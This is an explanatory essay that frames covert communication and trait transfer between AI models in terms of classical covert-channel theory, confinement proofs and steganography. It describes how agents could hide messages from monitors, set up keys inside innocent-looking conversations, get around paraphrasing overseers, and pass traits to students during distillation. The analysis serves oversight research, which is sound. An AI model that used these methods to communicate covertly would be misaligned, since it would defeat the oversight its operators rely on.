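# Influence Between AI Models as a Covert Channel Problem

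## Background: covert channels, confinement, and how one model's output reaches another

A covert channel is a path that carries information when nobody intended it to or when policy forbids it. Butler Lampson introduced the idea to computer security in 1973, and engineers have since used it to study how much a program can leak when it has no permission to send anything. The same question arises for AI models, because developers train models on text written by other models and have models work together by exchanging messages. This text can carry information that a person reading it doesn't notice.

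### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who wants to run a program on confidential data. The program, which Lampson called the service, belongs to someone else, its owner. The customer has to let the service read the data, but ordinary access control can keep the service away from everything else. The service can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, in which case the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence and can ask for compensation. Or it may pass the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to let a program use confidential data while guaranteeing that the program passes none of it to a third party. Lampson wanted the guarantee to hold for any program, including one written to escape confinement.

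One leak the note describes is through the bill, because the service's owner must get a copy to collect the money. If a fair charge is about $40, the service can pass information to its owner by charging $40.17 rather than $40.16, provided the owner knows what the cents stand for. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more.

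A service can leak data in cruder ways. If it has memory, it can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write to a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner may open, or send the owner a message. It can also signal through file locks or by varying how fast the whole machine runs. Lampson sorted these channels into storage that one program writes and another reads, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

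Later usage is broader. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, adopted the Defense Department's definition, which covers any channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. The padded bill is also a covert channel under that definition. The broader sense suits language models better because most of what could leak from them would travel inside output they are supposed to produce.

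Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program, is then enough to confine it. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, cannot run confined, so the customer has to trust it, and the supervisor has to close every leak that runs through it.

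Lampson expected fairly simple measures to work for stored values, once someone had identified all the kinds of storage. For the bill and the machine load, he proposed masking, in which the customer, rather than the confined program, determines what goes into the channel. The customer therefore writes the bill, which Lampson granted looks absurd at first. Purchase orders work the same way. The vendor publishes its prices, the buyer computes the sum, and the vendor can turn the job down. For the machine load, the supervisor makes the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding useless disk accesses. Where this uses too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

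All of these measures depend on knowing where the channels are. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity", and claimed only that his examples covered the kinds he had thought of.

### Storage channels, timing channels and side channels

In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value that the receiver can read. In Lampson's example of file locks, that value is only whether a file is open. Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so a service with read-only access can signal by opening a file that the service's owner is allowed to write to. When the owner's program tries to open the same file, it gets an error. An open file stands for 1 and a closed file for 0. Three such files are enough to send a steady stream of bits. The service sets the first file to the bit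 it is sending and opens the second to show that the bit is ready. The owner's program reads the bit and opens the third file to acknowledge it. Both programs then close their signalling files and start on the next bit.

In a timing channel, the receiver reads how long something takes. Gligor describes one that needs only a shared processor, on which the operating system gives each program turns, typically of 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. The sender uses one amount of its turn for a 0 and a different amount for a 1, and the receiver measures how long it has to wait. With no other program running, the receiver can read every bit correctly for some turn lengths. Other programs add noise, which the two sides can overcome with error-correcting codes, but these lower the rate. Gligor distinguishes storage channels from timing channels only because the official criteria do. In theory the two do not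 differ fundamentally, and replacing a storage channel's signalling files with a clock makes it a timing channel.

A side channel, by contrast, needs no cooperating sender. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering, distinguishes the two by intention, with side channels leaking information by accident and covert channels doing so on purpose. Anderson learned to program in 1972 on an IBM computer in Glasgow. The computer had a side channel, because a radio tuned to its clock frequency gave a loud whistle that varied with the data being processed. A school friend then used the same medium to send something on purpose, writing subroutines of different lengths that played a tune on the radio when the computer ran them in sequence.

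### Bits and entropy

Comparing channels requires a measure of how much they carry. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and based his measure on the number of possible messages. A device with two stable positions stores one bit. Ten such devices have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and store ten bits.

The result of a fair coin toss is also worth one bit. If the coin is biased, the result is less of a surprise on average, and entropy measures how much less. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the entropy in bits is

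H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With p = 0.5 this gives 1 bit, and with p = 0.9 it gives about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads gives 0 bits because the outcome is certain before the toss. With more than two outcomes, the formula has one such term for each.

The bill works the same way. If 1,024 amounts would all pass as reasonable and the service is free to choose among them, the bill can carry ten bits, and a customer who checks that the amount is reasonable removes none of those bits. This is the basic difficulty for an overseer, the person or system that enforces the policy and inspects the carrier (the bill, text or shared resource through which a signal passes). Overseers mostly check what a message means, but the channel's capacity comes from the choice among messages that would all pass that check.

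### What a language model does

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software around the model draws a token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Shannon had already treated written English as a source that picks each symbol with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. In his letter-by-letter imitations of English, each letter depended on at most the two before it. A current model uses its whole context, the text available to it when it produces the next token, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a working memory. The context often begins with a system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules for the conversation and is normally hidden from the user.

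A model can signal through its choice of token wherever several would do equally well. A choice among four equally acceptable words can carry two bits. Steganography uses such choices to hide a message inside an innocent-looking one.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine its probabilities. They stay fixed while the model answers, but fine-tuning changes them by training the finished model further on a chosen set of examples. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher model. So one model can affect another through the second model's context, for as long as the text stays there, or through the second model's weights, where the effect lasts until someone trains that model again.

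### Routes from one model to another

One model's output can reach another model's weights through training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that researchers use to study this route. They give a teacher model a system prompt containing a trait, meaning a behavioural disposition such as a love of cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the teacher's system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

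A developer can give the student the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled text. Each position then has a number for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands of numbers, rather than a single token. These probabilities can carry far more information than the text, and nobody can inspect them by reading.

One model's output can enter another's context through prompts and messages. These are the main route between agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps and use tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. *Despite Instructions* (2026) examines whether the goal of completing a task is enough for agents to form a covert channel when an ideal monitor audits every message between them. The agents start with no codebook and no side channel for agreeing on one. Apart from the messages, their only feedback is one bit per round indicating whether the team succeeded.

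Shared memory and files carry messages between models with a delay. A bare language model meets Lampson's first requirement by default, because its weights do not change between calls and it retains nothing from one call to the next. Many agents, however, keep notes for later sessions or work in a common folder. What one agent writes there enters another's context hours or weeks later, which is Lampson's leak through a service with memory. File names, the order of entries and the existence of a file can carry information, as well as the wording of a note.

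Shared hardware can carry information between programs without any text. Course slides from MIT's *Covert and Side Channels* list rates that researchers have reached between programs on the same machine, including 1.2 megabits per second through a processor's last-level cache and up to 4 megabits per second through parts of a graphics processor, with attacks that were not fully optimised. Most large models run on graphics processors. This route matters mostly for agents that can run their own code, because they can do whatever the sender in Gligor's example does. A model that only writes text has little control over caches and memory buses.

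### Lampson's roles in systems of models

The three parties and their bill have counterparts in both of the common arrangements.

| Lampson's setting | Teacher and student | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Developer training the student | Operator of the team |
| Service | Teacher model | Agent that holds confidential data, or that the operator does not trust |
| Owner, who must receive nothing | Student, which must not receive the trait | Agent or outsider that policy excludes |
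| Bill | Filtered training data | Messages, notes and files |
| Supervisor | Filter and training software | Software that routes messages and runs monitors |

In either arrangement, the service may be an untrusted model, which its operator must assume could act against their interests. Isolation and transitivity carry over fairly directly. An operator can cut an agent off from the network and can also confine every model that reads its output. The second step quickly becomes burdensome, because a useful model's output goes to many places.

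Masking is harder to apply to learned agents. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) changes one detail of Lampson's story. The billing routine is now part of a proprietary program that the customer can neither run nor certify, and the customer can check only that the amount is roughly plausible. The customer can therefore no longer write the bill, and the only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the channel's estimated capacity multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that learned agents put an overseer in much the same position. A cooperative task usually has many equally good solutions, and accidents of training decide which one the agents settle on. An overseer who cannot repeat the training can check that an output is acceptable, but not that an honest agent would have given the same one.

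The argument applies to teachers as well. A developer who could write the training data without the teacher would have no reason to use one. Masking would be trivial for lists of random numbers, since any random number generator could supply them, but in real distillation the developer uses the teacher for things like worked solutions and program code because it is good at producing them. A filter only restricts the form of the output, as Lampson suggested for bills. In the number experiments, each three-digit number can still carry a little under ten bits. If every answer held ten numbers, 10,000 answers could carry nearly a million bits. The filter does nothing to prevent a trait from using some of that capacity, though the trait may use very little.

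### An innocent receiver and an unwitting sender

The first of two differences from the classical case is the position of the receiver. Lampson's owner wants the data and knows how to decode it. A student model receives the signal without any such plan, because training adjusts its weights to fit whatever regularities the data contain. If the teacher's trait has left a trace in the data, the student may acquire the trait. The main harm is then corruption of the receiver itself, because the developer ends up with a model that behaves differently from the one intended. Disclosure is still possible between models, for instance when one firm's agent passes a client's records to another firm's agent.

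Computer security research has also considered the use of covert channels to corrupt a program's behaviour. Gligor gives the example of an accounts program that prints cheques it should not after receiving a covert signal from a user whose input it should not accept. This works only because the program contains a Trojan horse, hidden code that someone planted to act on the signal. If the Trojan horse is removed, the signal has no effect. A student model has no comparable part to remove, since distillation depends on the student readily absorbing patterns from data.

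Corruption also weakens Lampson's reassurance that bad service gives the customer evidence through its wrong outputs. A student can perform well on the task it trained for and show the trait somewhere else. In the number experiments, for example, the trait appears only when someone asks about animals. Whether the trait appears can also depend on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models under its default system prompt. When they tested it with no system prompt, the effect disappeared, so a developer who tested it that way would have missed the problem.

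The other difference is that the sender may not intend to signal. Nobody asks the teacher in these experiments to encode a preference for cats in numbers, and nothing suggests it tries to. Yet students sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

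Anderson's dividing line does not quite fit such a case, because the leak is accidental, as in a side channel, but no eavesdropper is trying to read it. Gligor's timing channels also require both sides to agree beforehand on what a long or a short wait stands for, and here there is no such agreement. An overseer who looks for a code, a motive or an instruction to collude may find none even though a trait has passed. Limits on capacity avoid this weakness because they depend on the channel and hold whatever the sender intends. So does noninterference, the property that one party's inputs make no difference to what another party observes. Intention matters again once the overseer puts a countermeasure in place, because a capable untrusted model might look for a way around a filter, while an accidental leak involves no such attempt.

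## Proofs about confinement: why it is considered unsolvable

Confinement is considered unsolvable because of three different claims. The first, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it leaks, is a theorem. The second, that nobody can list every shared resource through which a program might signal, rests on experience, and a proof about one operating system considerably weakens it. The third is that an output useful to its receiver cannot have a capacity of zero, and whether that is true depends on what makes the output useful.

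### Noninterference

All three claims need a definition of leaking. The standard one is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. They divided a system's users into high users, who work with secrets, and low users, who must learn nothing about those secrets. A system has this property if its outputs to low users depend only on low users' inputs, so that deleting every high user's commands from the system's history would not change any low output.

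Suppose a lawyer working on a secret merger shares a printer with a clerk who must not hear of it. The clerk can't open any of the lawyer's files. But the printer numbers all jobs in one sequence, so if the clerk's last two jobs were 17 and 18, the lawyer printed nothing in between, and if they were 17 and 19, the lawyer printed one job. By printing or not printing between the clerk's jobs, the lawyer can send the clerk one bit each time. No access rule forbids this, because the clerk reads only the clerk's own receipts. Noninterference does rule it out, because the clerk's job numbers depend on what the lawyer does. Numbering each user's jobs separately solves the problem if the job number is the clerk's only output. But the clerk may still have to wait while the lawyer's job prints, and if waiting time also counts as an output, the printer still violates noninterference.

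For a program P with a secret input h and a public input l, the condition is that

P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l,

where P(h, l) stands for everything a low user can observe. A language model draws its tokens at random, so for a model the two sides are probability distributions, and these have to be equal.

Noninterference is too strict for many ordinary systems. A login screen has to respond differently to a right and a wrong password, so it always reveals something about the password. Designers therefore allow specific exceptions and require noninterference everywhere else.

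### No procedure can decide whether a program leaks

The theorem about procedures follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D would loop forever if the procedure returned yes and stop if it returned no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops exactly if the procedure returns that it doesn't. The procedure is wrong about D, so it can't work for every program and input.

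This result also applies to leaks. Given any program A and input x, neither of which involves a secret, we can build a program B that runs A on x, discards A's output, and then prints a secret bit. If A runs forever, B prints nothing, whatever the secret is, but if A stops, B prints the secret, so B satisfies noninterference exactly when A never stops. Anyone with a procedure for deciding whether programs leak could apply it to B and learn whether A stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every A, none can decide for every program whether it leaks.

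This result rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, and measures that work whatever the program does, such as Lampson's total isolation, are unaffected. The result also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states. In principle, one could watch it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it was looping. This is little help in practice, because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ states.

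Undecidability matters little for a language model by itself. Computing the next token takes a limited amount of arithmetic and always finishes, so one could in principle check for leaks by trying every context. This is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts of 1,000 tokens. The result would also rarely be interesting, because a secret in the context will nearly always make some difference to the output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every token in the context can shift the probabilities of the next one. Undecidability matters more for agents that write and run their own code, because that code could be any program, including B.

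### Denning's lattice and the cost of safe rules

An overseer who can't have a perfect check can use one that may block some safe flows but never allows a forbidden one. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model provides rules for such a check by sorting information into classes and specifying which class may flow into which. A consultancy with two rival clients, North and South, might have four classes: public, North, South, and both. Public information may flow into any class, and information about either client may flow into "both". Nothing may flow back down, or between North and South. The classes form a lattice, so any two of them have a lowest class that may receive information from each. A report that draws on both clients' files belongs in "both", and only staff cleared for both clients may read it.

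A program checker can apply these rules without running the program. It gives every variable a class, and whenever the program assigns a value to a variable, the checker requires that everything used to compute the value be allowed to flow into that variable's class. It also has to catch indirect copying, as in the line "if secret = 1 then public := 1, else public := 0", which copies the secret bit without assigning it to the public variable. The checker therefore treats anything the program assigns inside such a branch as if it depended on the secret.

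This rule also rejects "if secret = 1 then public := 5, else public := 5", which is harmless because the public variable ends up as 5 either way. A programmer could change the checker to accept that line, but any checker that always finishes and never passes a leaking program must reject some harmless ones. Otherwise it could determine for every program whether it leaks, which is impossible.

Denning's rules carry over to language models if the software around the model treats it as a black box. Since any part of the context may have affected the output, the output gets the lowest class that may receive everything in the context. This rule is safe however the model works. But once an agent has read one file about North, everything it writes counts as confidential to North, even text unrelated to the file. After it also reads a file about South, only people cleared for both clients may see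 its answers. If someone can lower an answer's class because it looks harmless, the guarantee depends on whether that reader can tell that the text carries no hidden information.

### Biba's integrity model and the student

The lattice described so far protects secrets. In training, the main harm is corruption of the receiver, which Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s addresses. Its levels rank information by trustworthiness. Whereas the secrecy rules stop a program from reading from a higher level or writing to a lower one, Biba's rules stop it from reading from a lower level or writing to a higher one. Gligor's accounts program breaks these rules when a covert signal makes it print cheques. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read anything, but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

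Under the looser version, a student that trains on an untrusted model's outputs becomes untrusted too, and so does any later model that trains on the student's outputs. A developer who filters the outputs and then trusts the student is using the filter to raise the data's trust level. A filter that only restricts the form of the data is not good enough to justify that.

Distillation also violates noninterference by design. If the teacher is the input and the student's behaviour is the output, noninterference would require the student to behave the same whichever teacher supplied the data. An expert and a teacher that answered at random would have to produce identical students. No developer would want that, because the purpose of distillation is to make the student depend on the teacher.

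Developers want something narrower. If S(k, t) is the student of a teacher with skill k and trait t, they want S to vary with k but require that

S(k, t₁) = S(k, t₂) for all t₁ and t₂.

This is still noninterference, applied only to the trait. In an ordinary program, k and t could be separate variables with separate labels, and Denning's rules could keep them apart. A neural network stores both in the same weights, and nobody knows how to separate them cleanly. The computation that produces the outputs that teach the skill also involves the trait.

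### When a useful output must have capacity

A channel has zero capacity exactly when its output has the same distribution for every input, which is the same condition as noninterference. If an output is useful because it depends on what the sender knows, some capacity has to remain. Schroeder de Witt makes the more general claim that a channel's capacity cannot be reduced to zero while the system remains useful.

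Most work anyone would give to a language model leaves the sender room to signal, but some useful outputs don't. If a service charges a flat monthly fee, the amount on the bill can't carry any information about the customer's data. Even an output that is hard to produce can leave no room for a signal. Suppose a customer asks an untrusted service for the prime factors of a large number, in order of size. There is only one right answer, and the customer can check it by testing that each factor is prime and multiplying them together, so the service can't hide a secret in a correct answer. If the factors may come in any order, a number with five different prime factors has 120 correct answers, and the choice among them can carry almost seven bits. Even with a fixed order, the service can signal by refusing to answer or by answering late.

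As with Lampson's bill, the channel's capacity depends on how many different outputs would pass the overseer's checks. For essays, advice and computer programs, that number is enormous. Some tasks can be put in a form that allows only one such output. For those tasks, the claim that a useful output must leak information is false, although a model could still leak information by refusing or by varying when it responds.

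### The seL4 proof

The remaining claim, that nobody can list every shared resource, goes back to Lampson. Schroeder de Witt argues that learned agents make listing them harder because these agents have no complete specification to certify them against. Tools for examining a model's internals can find a channel only where a person can understand what the tools show, and deliberate obfuscation can prevent that.

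An operating system, on the other hand, can have a complete specification. The strongest counterexample to the claim that confinement is unsolvable is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) gives a mathematical proof that the kernel enforces rules about information flow. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step.

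To use seL4 in this way, an operator divides the machine into partitions and states which may send information to which. The proof holds even if every program in every partition is malicious, they all work together, and they know the kernel's code and how the operator has set it up.

The theorem compares two possible states of the machine, for any partition p and any number of steps n. Suppose the two states agree on the contents of p, on the scheduler's data, and on every partition that the policy allows to influence p within n steps, directly or through others. Then p will have the same contents in both after n steps, however else the states differ. The rest of the machine therefore cannot have affected the contents of p. This property is noninterference for the contents of partitions. A partition may learn that others have been running, because the schedule is fixed and public, but not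 what they did.

Murray and colleagues proved the theorem for a specification shorter than the C code. The result also held for the code because an earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had established that the code does only what the specification allows. Proving the theorem took another 51 person-months, nearly half of it spent removing choices that the specification had left open. If a specification permits two results and programs can see which one occurs, the code's choice between them could depend on a secret. Any visible choice of this kind was therefore a potential channel and had to be removed before the theorem could be proved. A language model, by contrast, makes such a choice nearly every time it draws a token.

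The work also found channels that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. In seL4, a program needs a token called a capability to use an object such as a block of memory. The kernel deletes an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. The effect of deleting a capability therefore depends on whether another partition still has one for the same object, and this difference can carry a signal. The team closed the channel by requiring the operator to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, in a place that no partition can reach. Another channel used interrupts, the signals that devices send to the processor when they need a response. The team closed it by requiring the operator to switch off all interrupts except the timer's.

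The result holds only if the operator sets the system up correctly, the machine has one processor, and devices do not access memory directly. Murray and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code were correct. *Above and Beyond* (Murray and Sewell, 2013) reports that later work removed the need to trust the compiler. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. Murray and colleagues give the example of someone who moves the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forgets to clear them when switching partitions. Programs could then leave messages in those registers, and the proof might still hold because the mathematical model of the machine doesn't include them. The proof covers every channel in the model, but someone still has to check that the model matches the machine.

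The proof also leaves out timing channels. A partition can overrun its turn by making a request to the kernel just before the turn ends, and partitions that share a processor cache can affect how fast each other's programs run. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully exclude timing channels on modern commodity hardware, so designers can only reduce them.

Even so, seL4 shows that confinement is possible for storage channels, against any program, if the kernel is small enough and the policy simple enough. It also provides integrity in Biba's sense. An earlier proof by Thomas Sewell and others showed that a partition with only read access to another cannot change anything in it. Murray and colleagues used that result to rule out forbidden flows into ordinary partitions, and a separate argument to rule out those into the scheduler.

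A large language model would not easily meet the proof's assumptions, because graphics processors normally move data by accessing memory directly. More fundamentally, the theorem covers only flows that the policy forbids. If the policy lets one partition send messages to another, the sender may put anything in them. An operator could use a kernel like seL4 to make sure that an untrusted model communicates only through its written answers, but those answers could still carry hidden information.

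### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described the problem of inspecting written messages through the example of two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a secret message. Encryption would not help, since a letter full of gibberish would give them away. They have to write letters that look innocent and still carry the plan.

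Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of innocent texts, C, or of texts with hidden messages, S. Cachin measured how far apart these are by their relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)],

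where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose an honest prisoner begins half of all letters with "Hello" and half with "Hi", while a prisoner who is hiding messages uses "Hello" 60% of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.03 bits per letter. If the warden accepts a fixed rate of false accusations, the chance that the best test misses the plot eventually halves with about every 34 more letters. If the relative entropy is zero, reading more letters never helps, and the warden can only guess. Cachin called this perfect security.

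A text can carry a hidden message and still have exactly the distribution of innocent text if the prisoners share a secret key. To anyone without the key, the hidden message is as random as the choices an honest writer would have made anyway. Cachin's warden knows everything about the system except the key, has unlimited computing power, and is passive, meaning he reads the letters but does not change them.

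Cachin warned that the result is only as good as the model of innocent text. If innocent messages are random bits, ordinary encryption with a random key is perfectly secure under the definition, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The prisoners need to know what innocent letters really look like, and nobody knows this exactly for letters written by people.

Perfect security need not make the channel negligible either. In earlier perfectly secure schemes, the hidden message's share of the text shrank toward zero as the text grew longer. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a perfectly secure channel can have a positive capacity, so that the hidden message grows in proportion to the text. Their proof applies when the innocent text consists of independent symbols from one distribution and the two sides share a secret key.

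Language models remove much of Cachin's difficulty, because a model's software computes the exact probability of each next token. If the innocent text is a language model's output, a sender with access to those probabilities knows its distribution. In 2022 Christian Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and colleagues published a perfectly secure method that can use such distributions. Their main theorem concerns couplings, which are joint distributions of two random quantities that leave each quantity's own distribution unchanged. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the theorem as saying that an encoding of messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the scrambled messages with innocent text. The secure encodings that convey the most information come from the couplings with the lowest entropy.

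Before using the method, the two sides must share a secret key that they use only once, and the receiver must be able to model the sender's probabilities at least in part. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) also reports that the receiver gets some bits wrong and that the computation is slow for vocabularies of the size that language models use. These limits make the method less convenient, but they do not help an overseer who only reads the text.

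### Overseers with limited computing time

A real overseer has limited computing power, so weaker guarantees are enough to defeat it. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) requires only that no warden with a realistic amount of computing time have more than a negligible advantage in telling text with a hidden message from innocent text. This must hold even if the warden can look at as many innocent messages as it likes and choose the secret messages that the sender has to hide.

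They prove that such hiding is possible if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of ordinary cryptography needs the same assumption. The proof shows that anyone who could detect the hidden messages could also break the cryptographic function behind them. The construction requires a shared key and innocent text that is unpredictable enough. Each block of text must have a minimum entropy of more than one bit, which means that even the most likely block, given everything before it, has a probability below one half. The same construction works for every channel that meets this condition, and nobody needs to know the exact distribution of the text.

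The sender must be able to sample innocent text at will, and to sample repeatedly from the same point. Hopper and colleagues called this requirement the weakest point of their constructions. A person who tries to write several independent versions of the same sentence will probably fail, and a warden could exploit the resulting patterns. The assumption is much more realistic for a language model, and the weakness minor, because software can run the model many times from the same context. Hopper and colleagues also proved, in the 2009 journal version, that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample innocent text.

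Two agents from different companies would not normally share a secret key. Von Ahn and Hopper point out in *Public-Key Steganography* (2004) that perfect security is impossible without one, because an overseer with unlimited time could work out from public information whatever the receiver can. Hiding from an overseer with limited time is still possible, and their paper gave the first methods proven to do it. The two agents need no earlier contact, but each must be able to learn the other's public key, the published half of a key pair whose other half stays private.

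*Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2026) removes that requirement. It shows that two agents with no shared secret can agree on a key within an innocent-looking conversation and then use it to hide messages. The result depends on a condition on the conversation's entropy, which Schroeder de Witt describes as mild in a comparison of the assumptions behind these methods. The conversation is guaranteed to be undetectable only to an overseer who has limited computing time and does nothing but read. The theorem rules out the hope, left open by earlier results, that a team of agents could not hide anything from a reader unless someone had given them a key beforehand.

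None of these theorems shows that any existing model communicates covertly or would do so unprompted. They are about what two parties can do if both follow a suitable method. An overseer can still interfere by altering messages. Hopper and colleagues had a version of their result for wardens who do this, but only if their power to alter messages is limited. According to Schroeder de Witt, the later methods tolerate at most some simple kinds of noise and give no general guarantee against an overseer who changes the text on purpose, for example by paraphrasing it. Agents might get round this by resending whatever the overseer had spoiled. An overseer can also pose as one of the agents and see whether the other tries to start a hidden conversation. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's method does not protect against this, but von Ahn and Hopper's does, because its agents can recognise each other by their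 public keys.

The other option is to remove the entropy. When a task has only one acceptable answer, as with the ordered prime factors, the text has no entropy to exploit and the theorems do not apply. However, this restricts the model to tasks of that kind.

It is also unclear what "innocent" means for an untrusted model. The theorems compare message-bearing text with an honest sender's text, whose distribution is known. That comparison makes sense if an agent uses a separate, honest model to write its messages. But if the suspect model writes the text itself, there may be no honest version to compare it with. Its ordinary output could already contain the signal, in which case an overseer who compared later outputs with earlier ones would find no difference.

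### Why an accidental leak is easier to detect in principle

The theorems should not be applied to subliminal learning, where a trait passes without any plan. Cachin's analysis uses the standard result that processing data cannot increase the relative entropy between two distributions, and training a student is a way of processing data. Suppose a teacher with a trait and an otherwise identical teacher without it produced data with the same distribution. Students that started from the same weights and trained in the same way on either set would then be equally likely to show the trait. So if the trait does pass, the two teachers' data must differ in distribution.

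In the prisoners' problem, the warden cannot detect the message because he lacks the key. A developer who trains a student model knows its starting weights and the training method, and no secret key hides the difference in the data from the developer. The trait therefore cannot be perfectly hidden in this case, and a good enough test on enough data would find traces of it.

The difference may still be very hard to find. It could be spread thinly over thousands of answers in a form that simple statistics would not reveal, and the developer would need comparable data from a teacher already known to be free of the trait. The most direct test is to train one student on each set and compare how they behave, but the developer also has to ask the students the right questions.

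## Calculations of channel capacity

An overseer who cannot close a channel can still try to calculate its capacity, which is the maximum rate at which it can carry information. Noninterference does not distinguish a channel that leaks one bit a year from one that leaks a million bits a second, because both violate it. Engineers can calculate capacity for many channels between programs on one computer, and part of the method also works for text from a language model.

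### Counting the possible signals

If every signal arrives intact, capacity depends only on how many different signals fit into a given time. Shannon defined it as

C = lim log₂ N(T) / T as T grows,

where N(T) is the number of different signals that last exactly T. A teleprinter that sends n symbols per second from a set of 32 has a capacity of 5n bits per second, because each symbol is a choice among 2⁵ possibilities.

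The calculation is more complicated when some symbols last longer than others. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) describes a timing channel that Jonathan Millen had earlier analysed with Shannon's method. The receiver repeatedly sends the computer the same query and always gets the same reply. The reply takes one clock tick if the sender leaves the machine alone, which stands for 0, and two ticks if the sender interferes, which stands for 1.

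A signal that lasts t ticks must end in one of these two symbols. If it ends in a 0, any signal of t − 1 ticks can come before it, and if it ends in a 1, any signal of t − 2 ticks can. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

There is one signal of one tick and there are two signals of two ticks, so the numbers run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which is the Fibonacci sequence. Ten ticks allow 89 signals, or about 6.5 bits. As t grows, each number becomes a fixed multiple x of the one before, and x has to satisfy

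x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1.

The positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The capacity is its base-2 logarithm, about 0.69 bits per tick. If a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, the capacity is about 69 bits per second.

Simpler ways of using the same channel are slower. Moskowitz (1990) points out in *Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel* that the two sides get 0.5 bits per tick if they set aside two ticks for every bit. If the receiver instead repeats the query as soon as a reply arrives, and the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, a bit takes 1.5 ticks on average and the rate rises to 0.67. To reach 0.69, the sender has to use the shorter symbol about 62% of the time. Each symbol then carries 0.96 bits instead of 1, but takes 1.38 ticks on average instead of 1.5.

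In many real channels, the time a bit takes also depends on the bit before it. Gligor works through an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix built for handling secrets. The system keeps a table of files in use, which has limited room. The sender signals by filling the table or freeing a place in it, and the receiver checks whether it can open a file. On the machine in the example, opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and each bit needed two switches between programs at 3 milliseconds each. In total, a bit took 18 milliseconds if the table stayed full, 18.4 if it went from full to having room, 18.2 if it still had room, and 30 if it went from having room to full.

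Millen's method writes one equation for each state of the channel. If F(t) counts the signals of length t that start with a full table, and R(t) those that start with room in it, then

F(t) = F(t − 18) + R(t − 18.4)

R(t) = R(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30).

Both numbers grow at the same rate in the long run, and that rate gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. A cruder method that averages the four times gives 47.28. The two results are close because three of the four times are nearly equal. Gligor warns that the crude method can substantially underestimate the capacity when the times differ a lot, for instance after an engineer slows down only the failed attempts.

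### Noise and mutual information

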